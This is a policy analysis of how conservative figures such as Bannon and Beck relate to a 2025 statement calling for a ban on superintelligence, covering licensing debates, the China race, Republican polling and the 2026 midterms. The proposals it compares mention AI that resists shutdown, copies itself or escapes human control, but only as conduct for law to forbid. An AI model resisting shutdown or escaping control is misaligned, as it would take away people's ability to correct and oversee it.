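The Atomic Energy Commission is an ambiguous model for an AI commission because its role changed. Congress created it in 1946 and at first put nearly all nuclear material under government ownership. From 1954 the commission licensed private reactors while also promoting nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 after critics complained that it could not do both jobs properly. An AI commission modeled on the 1946 version would give the federal government even more control than the Sanders proposal that Beck rejected, while one modeled on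 the later version could become too close to the companies it supervised. Bannon already distrusts those companies' calls for regulation. He told the assembly that they hoped to leave the public with the risks, including the cost of any bailouts.

Bannon's preference for executive action also seems to conflict with the Declaration he had endorsed six months earlier. One of its principles is that major decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". He could answer that voters elected Trump, or that emergency orders would last only until Congress acted.

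Sanders announced at the assembly that he would introduce a bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that it would forbid developers to create AI that could surpass human cognition and performance, overthrow governments, or defeat commands to shut down. The bill is closer to the statement than anything Bannon proposed that week, but neither Bannon nor Beck is known to have supported it.

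Bannon does not appear to have announced a new policy since signing. When Meta's chief AI officer later warned that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted politicians who demanded action in response, including Sanders and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari. Ansari asked for a ban. Common Dreams is a progressive site and may not have looked for conservatives who agreed.

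### Have the signers kept to the statement?

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would decide | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Beck's amendment, December 2025 | Legal personhood and rights for AI | Congress and the states | Another constitutional amendment |
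| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Developing superintelligence; AI that copies or improves itself or resists shutdown | Scientists and the public for superintelligence; independent reviewers for other highly autonomous systems | The statement's two conditions for superintelligence; nothing specified for the rest |
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Deploying potentially dangerous models without approval | The federal government | Government approval of each model after testing |
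| Bannon's plan, September 2026 | Chinese access to American AI technology; unregulated AI at home | The president, then perhaps a regulator | Nothing specified |

Only the Declaration clearly applies the statement, with slightly easier conditions. Beck's amendment deals with a different subject. It is compatible with a ban but would matter most if the ban failed and somebody built a machine with a plausible claim to rights.

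Bannon has narrowed his demand. The May letter keeps one idea from the statement, that a company should have to show its system is safe before it goes ahead, but applies it to release instead of development. His September plan would contradict the statement only if his regulator could let an American company build superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support, and he has not said whether it could. His endorsement of the Declaration suggests that he may want a ban on superintelligence and licences for everything else. But the reports of his remarks at an event FLI organised, where he spoke on the same stage as Sanders, do not show him asking for the prohibition that he and FLI had promoted a year earlier.

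The retreat looks smaller beside what Max Tegmark did. Pressed to explain how a ban would work, he too described a system of licences.

### Ball's objection to a workable ban

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had called the statement silly, pressed Tegmark on it in a late 2025 debate, which the podcast The Cognitive Revolution carried in its episode *Superintelligence*. Ball began with the need for a legal definition. He guessed that by about 2030 an AI would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the dangers Tegmark feared. A law broad enough to cover superintelligence might ban that system too. In practice, he thought, legislators would tolerate the next generation of models and forbid the one after it.

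Ball's more serious argument was that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it. Somebody has to build at least large parts of it and study them under tight constraints. Under a ban, he argued, only a specially authorised group could do that, which would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. He imagined "a global governmental cartel of some kind", but doubted that countries would cooperate well enough to create one.

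If he is right, scientists could reach the consensus the statement requires only through work that it prohibits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, told Ball that the condition was probably added as a compromise to attract people like him.

Tegmark replied in the debate that a law would not need to define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society will not accept, and companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system would not cause them. For a very powerful system, that would include showing that people could keep it under control. He compared this with how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, citing thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that he said had left over 100,000 American babies without arms or legs. That figure is far too high. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the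 United States because the FDA had refused to approve it, which supports his argument better than his own account does.

Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and later noted that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself. Still, a licensing system would work as a ban as long as no company could prove that its superintelligence was controllable. Any company could also apply, which partly answers the fear of a monopoly. But the proposal does not explain how a company could safely gather the proof, and experts would approve the result without the public support that the statement requires.

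thezvi records other replies from the original argument online. A participant called Simeon noted that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and thought Ball had imagined an arrangement with far more centralisation than safety required. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned Ball's picture of how a ban would work, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing.

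The answer to Alexander depends on how likely disaster is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments did not create something like an FDA for AI. Ball gave a figure well under 1 percent, and later wrote that he had made it up on the spot because he does not take the concept seriously. On Ball's view, a global authority would be a terrible thing to accept for protection against a remote danger. If Tegmark is even roughly right, accepting one could be justified.

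Ball's objection is especially awkward for nationalists. A ban that bound every country would probably need inspectors with access to American as well as Chinese data centres, and officials who could overrule an elected American government. Bannon complains that a handful of people in Silicon Valley make decisions for everybody, but the same complaint would apply to a handful of officials in Geneva. Many of Beck's listeners already distrust the World Economic Forum, which has no power to make laws. A nationalist could ask for a ban in the United States alone, but that would leave other countries free to continue. A nationalist could also let only the American government do the permitted research, but a secretive American project would give other countries a strong reason to continue their own. Bannon and Beck do not seem to have answered Ball.

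### Three answers to "China will build it"

Shepard and Birnbaum report that on the day Bannon and Sanders spoke, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, raised the familiar objection that the country cannot have a moratorium on AI development because "We will lose the race." Three people who want to restrain superintelligence have answered this objection in different ways.

Tegmark argued that China would restrain its AI companies out of self-interest. He told Beck that racing to build something nobody can control would be a "suicide race". In his later debate with Ball, he said the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He thought Beijing watched its AI companies more closely than Washington watched its own, and was able and willing to stop them. He expected American security officials to reach the same conclusion about their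 own companies. On this view, neither a treaty nor Ball's cartel is necessary, because each government would restrain its own firms.

As evidence, Tegmark repeated a story from Elon Musk, who claimed to have warned senior Chinese officials in the spring of 2023 that a superintelligence would run China instead of the Communist Party. Tegmark said China issued its first AI regulations within about a month. This evidence is weak because the story is second-hand and the timing does not show that the warning had any effect. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution and signed the statement, admitted that a real ban by one country alone would carry competitive risks that are hard to dismiss.

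Miller also thinks each country would stop for its own sake once it understood the danger, but he wants laws and treaties to make the halt worldwide. These would give more protection against a government that changes its mind, but they again raise Ball's question of who would enforce the agreement. Tristan Harris offered one reason for hope when he signed the statement. He said Xi had personally asked that his last meeting with Joe Biden include a commitment to keep AI out of the two countries' nuclear command systems. The precedent is modest because neither leader had much to gain from letting AI launch his missiles, while some leaders may believe they have a great deal to gain from superintelligence.

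Bannon wants to use coercion to stop China's AI programme, by denying China American chips and technology and expelling Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. "I want to shut it down," he told NPR. The United States could then take its time over regulation. This answer suits a nationalist best of the three, because it requires neither trust in Beijing nor an international authority.

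It depends on his exaggerated claim that America can shut China's programme down because "we give them everything". Losing the best chips would slow Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but they have their own engineers and models. Expelling researchers could even help them. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study cited by NPR. The United States made this mistake in 1955, when it deported Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

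The plan also does nothing by itself to stop an American company from building superintelligence. Tegmark and Miller think such a system would be as dangerous as a Chinese one, and the statement doesn't distinguish between them. Bannon wants rules at home too, but in his speech he put the quarantine first, so the main restraint on American companies would have to wait for a campaign against China that might never be complete.

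Cutting China off could weaken the other two answers as well. Under that pressure, the Chinese government may decide it needs the most powerful AI it can build, whatever the risk, and would have less reason to sign a treaty. Cutting China off would also mean treating possible allies as enemies, such as the chief executive of Zhipu AI, who, according to Labenz, signed the same statement as Bannon.

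## How far do the signers speak for the right?

Many Republican voters share Bannon's and Beck's unease about AI. In independent polls from 2026, slightly more than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast or the government had done too little to regulate it. It is less clear how many would ban superintelligence, because FLI did not publish a party breakdown of its poll on that question. The signers have had less success with the White House, where most of Trump's advisers wanted to build AI faster. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats gained the most from anger at the AI industry.

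### FLI's poll

FLI released a poll alongside the statement as evidence that ordinary Americans agreed with the famous signers. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the national population. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces what respondents read about "superhuman AI", which the firm defined almost exactly as the statement's preamble defines superintelligence. Respondents read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow human-level AI within months or weeks. They also rated lists of possible benefits, such as an end to disease, and risks, such as human extinction.

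Transformer reported that 30 percent said superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. FLI added the two groups to get its headline figure of 64 percent, but only the second group held roughly the statement's position. The first group would presumably oppose superhuman AI even if scientists and the public agreed to it, a position closer to Bannon's theological views than to the statement he signed.

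The other well-known figure is the 5 percent who wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes this as support for "fast, unregulated development". Max Tegmark then inverted the figure in the launch release, where Hardin quoted him as saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95 percent includes people who were undecided and about 11 percent who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

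The 5 percent figure also depends on making people choose a single option. When respondents rated several approaches separately, 39 percent of daily AI users and 52 percent of people who work in AI supported "unrestricted development". Still, 73 percent of adults overall supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 12 percent opposed it.

Bryson Gillette described the 64 percent as "ideologically comparable to adults overall", so the group probably included conservatives. Of the 16 percent who accepted development under current conditions, 47 percent were Republicans. If Republicans made up about two-fifths of the sample, a little under one in five Republicans were in this group. Enthusiasm for superintelligence is therefore more common on the right, but most Republicans do not seem to share it.

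Republicans most favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and their second choice was regulation like that for software. An immediate pause was not in the top three for either Republicans or Democrats. Conservatives were also more likely to trust nobody for guidance on AI safety (29 percent, against about one in five adults overall). That could become a problem for the statement's first condition, because a scientific consensus won't reassure people who don't believe the scientists.

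FLI encouraged independent researchers to run more studies like this one, but the next survey came from the same firm, Bryson Gillette. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 58 percent of the 1,000 registered voters surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This does not show that opposition had fallen from 64 percent, because the firm surveyed voters instead of all adults. It also changed the question, so someone who wanted proof of safety first could have answered either way.

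### Republicans in the polls of 2026

Two of the best sources on Republican opinion are academic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults for the University of Pennsylvania. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago.

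Other polls have sponsors with more of a stake in the results. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, paid for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which surveyed 750 Republican voters. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, ran a June poll that the Miami Herald covered. Scott Rasmussen, a commercial pollster, surveyed 1,000 voters for the Napolitan News Service (2026).

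| Poll | Date in 2026 | View | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 53 percent | 77 percent |
| Napolitan News Service | March | Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 48 percent | 42 percent |
| ARI | May | Support for a plan Trump was considering to test advanced AI before release | 77 percent | Not surveyed |
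| AI Policy Institute, in the Miami Herald | June | Support for a formal review process for AI models | 64 percent | 76 percent |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September | AI is developing too quickly | 54 percent | 76 percent |

The two academic polls show a narrow majority of Republicans favoring more caution. The margin of error is wider for one party than for the whole sample, so the true share could be slightly under half. None of these five questions was about superintelligence.

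Republicans agreed with Beck more clearly about control. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should treat keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important priority, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. But that is easy to support, since hardly anyone argues against human control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, which are the administration's two main reasons for not slowing down.

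Bannon's warnings about jobs seem to have had less effect on Republicans than on Democrats. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 32 percent of employed Republicans said they worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 50 percent of employed Democrats. The gap fits Charlie Kirk's expectation that Democratic voters would suffer first.

Support for regulation may also depend on who would do the regulating. Republicans used to be more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026, when Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, Democrats had become more doubtful. Some people who trusted Trump's officials to control AI might not trust those of a Democratic president.

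### How wording and sponsors affect the figures

The highest Republican figure in the table comes from the only question that mentioned Trump. ARI told Republican voters that the president was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks, then asked whether they supported it. Just before that, ARI had asked how worried they were that terrorists or hostile governments could exploit AI. The 83 percent who said they were worried would have found it awkward to then oppose testing.

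A month later, an AI Policy Institute poll found that Republican support for a formal review was 13 points lower. Trump's name may explain some of the gap, but the institute also described a different policy and surveyed different voters. Trump had meanwhile issued his order for voluntary assessments, so some Republicans may have thought he had dealt with the problem. Measuring the effect of Trump's name would require a poll that showed it to a random half of respondents.

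Rasmussen asked voters which was the bigger risk, lightly regulated companies or strict rules that might let China take the lead. More Republicans chose the companies, though the mention of China might have been expected to push them toward the other answer. Almost a quarter of all voters were unsure, and the Napolitan News Service called the question complicated. Many people are probably forming a view while they answer. In the summer of 2026, 28 percent of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they had heard little or nothing about AI.

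A poll's sponsor can influence the result without inventing answers, by choosing the questions and publicising the figures that best support its case. Mark Beall, a signer whose job was to lobby for AI legislation, said in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) that voters' message was "clear" and that they wanted such legislation now. The same release reported that 55 percent of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent were more excited about its growth, but voters who are concerned about AI may not want any particular law.

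The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group critical of the AI industry, reported that 71 percent of voters viewed AI's effect on society negatively. This figure combines two of the four descriptions offered in the survey, "a big threat", which only 36 percent chose, and "concerning". In response to suspicions of bias, the institute noted that respondents, if anything, thought the survey favoured AI. That makes deliberate slanting less likely, but the 71 percent still includes people who are merely concerned.

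### The case for building faster

The tech right objects to the statement mainly because of competition with China. According to Axios, the prevailing view inside the White House in May 2026 was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state laws. Even officials who favoured testing AI models had backed away from giving the government power to approve them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI. That position would rule out the global enforcement that some of the ban's supporters want.

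Sriram Krishnan, who dismissed the statement as a "Stop AI" letter, has described winning the AI race largely in terms of market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. By that measure, a ban on superintelligence alone would do America little harm. It would do more harm if superintelligence brought military dominance and someone could build it fairly soon, which Krishnan doubts.

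David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, doubted the usual account of how AI could destroy humanity. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "doomers" had expected one system to improve itself rapidly and leave every rival behind, but the leading companies' models had stayed close in ability. He thought this competition would prevent a dangerous concentration of power. His argument partly addresses Bannon's fear of a few men ruling everyone else, but not Beck's fear of losing control, because several companies could each build a system it could not control.

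Sacks also thought some warnings about AI were a business strategy, and he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller firms. Bannon, his opponent, came to share that suspicion. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026, leaders of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Self-interest could explain part of that request, as Sacks and Bannon might both argue, but not all of it, because a company that slows down also gives up sales.

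James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the case for economic growth in his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist*, two years before the statement. He blames excessive caution and regulation for part of America's slow growth since the early 1970s, with nuclear power as a leading example. The institute does not take official positions, so this is his own view. A conservative who accepts his history will suspect that a ban on one kind of AI would spread to others, and that nobody would count the cures and inventions it prevented.

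Nuclear power is a useful comparison for both sides. Overregulating reactors did harm, but a reactor accident leaves survivors who can write better rules. If superintelligence could cause extinction, too little caution would do far more harm. The growth argument therefore depends heavily on Sacks being right that the danger is remote.

### Rival coalitions and dissent in conservative media

The split over AI among Trump's supporters in Washington goes beyond a tech right that wants it and a populist right that fears it. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, a White House correspondent for the conservative Daily Signal, told Bannon's viewers that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention, as Perrotta (2026) reports in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. One coalition, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, wants faster development.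 The others are populists worried about jobs, national security officials worried about Chinese influence, and pro-family groups worried about suicides and sexual deepfakes.

Mitchell said these last three were united against the first. If so, Bannon's side has more allies than its setbacks in the White House suggest. But fear of China can be a reason to build AI faster as well as to restrict it, and a pro-family group could be satisfied with a law on chatbots. As she described them, none of the three was organised around superintelligence. Bannon called the dispute probably the most important fight he had seen in Washington, but conceded that most of the public had not noticed it yet.

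Populist media have dissenters too. Wynton Hall of Breitbart warned that fears about jobs help the left, and Jordan Schachtel accused Humans First of being a front for effective altruists. Jon Stokes, who interviewed Bannon for Blaze Media, is closer to Bannon than either. He thinks every argument about AI is really about whether few people or many will hold power, and he wants many to hold it.

Stokes supports open models. He accuses the big AI companies of exaggerating these models' danger so that regulators will leave the technology to them. He also hopes that neither America nor China wins the AI race decisively, which both Bannon and Sacks would reject. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would probably require governments to watch who trains powerful models, and Stokes's allies would resist that. He sees little need for a ban anyway, because he does not believe in superintelligence.

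He played down the complaint about water by saying that American golf courses use about 30 times as much as data centres, though that ratio seems to hold only for water used on site. He took electricity more seriously. He estimated that AI used about 0.8 percent of the country's power in 2024, too little to explain a 25 percent rise in household bills over a decade, but he expected its share to grow fast. National averages also don't show how much a new data centre strains a town's grid or wells.

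Stokes thought Bannon's vision of a malevolent machine god was wrong but could be politically powerful, especially when combined with concerns about bills and jobs.

### Trump and Congress

Trump did not move towards a ban in 2026. By 14 September, the day before Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke at FLI's assembly in Washington, Trump had rejected guardrails on AI and said the only one it needed was a strong, smart president, Axios reported. Bannon prefers executive action to legislation and wanted Trump to act, so he could agree that Trump should take charge, but Trump was telling the public that rules were unnecessary.

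On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The outside auditor cannot prohibit a project, unlike the independent reviewers in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. There is no evidence that Bannon or Beck influenced the accord. Some of the companies had already called for restraint, and a voluntary accord suited a president who did not want new laws.

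Republicans in Congress went further than Trump, but their bills do not show the signers' influence either. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. It would require developers to submit the most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. Officials would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence. That brings the bill closer to the statement than Hawley's bills on layoffs and chatbots, but he introduced it three weeks before the statement came out. The bill to ban superintelligence announced at FLI's assembly came from Sanders and Greg Casar, both on the left.

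### The November 2026 elections

Bannon had predicted that AI would dominate the midterm elections. It did become a major issue, but Democrats benefited. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they won control of Congress and that opposition to data centres helped them in several important races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, both appealed to this opposition while defeating Republican incumbents. Voters who object to a data centre are often thinking about their electricity bills, so their votes are little evidence of what they think about superintelligence.

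The tech right spent heavily on the losing side. Elon Musk gave about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to Republicans.

Much of the industry's campaigning went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back the largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network also supported two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, with more than $500,000, and both lost, according to the Daily Caller News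 Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Public First had also supported several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Since each side backed Republicans who lost, the national swing to the Democrats probably explains these defeats better than the candidates' views on AI do.

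It is also hard to say how much AI mattered to voters. The Daily Caller News Foundation cited exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Shortly before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. These findings are compatible, because a voter may agree that AI mattered when a pollster brings it up, yet still put prices or immigration first when choosing from a list. The exit question also combined AI with data centres, so it could not separate fear of the technology from anger about data centres being built.

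The industry's committees had already become more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed this change to a backlash in both parties. The two largest AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

A Republican primary would better show what the right wants, because a candidate there can oppose the AI industry without helping a Democrat. But two of the best-known primaries contested over AI were Democratic. In New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who lost his bid for Congress. In North Carolina, Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee survive a progressive challenger.

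Nobody has shown that Bannon or Beck changed the result of a race. After the election, Casar said the new Democratic majority in the House must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. If Congress votes on a ban in 2027, Democrats will decide when, but Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.
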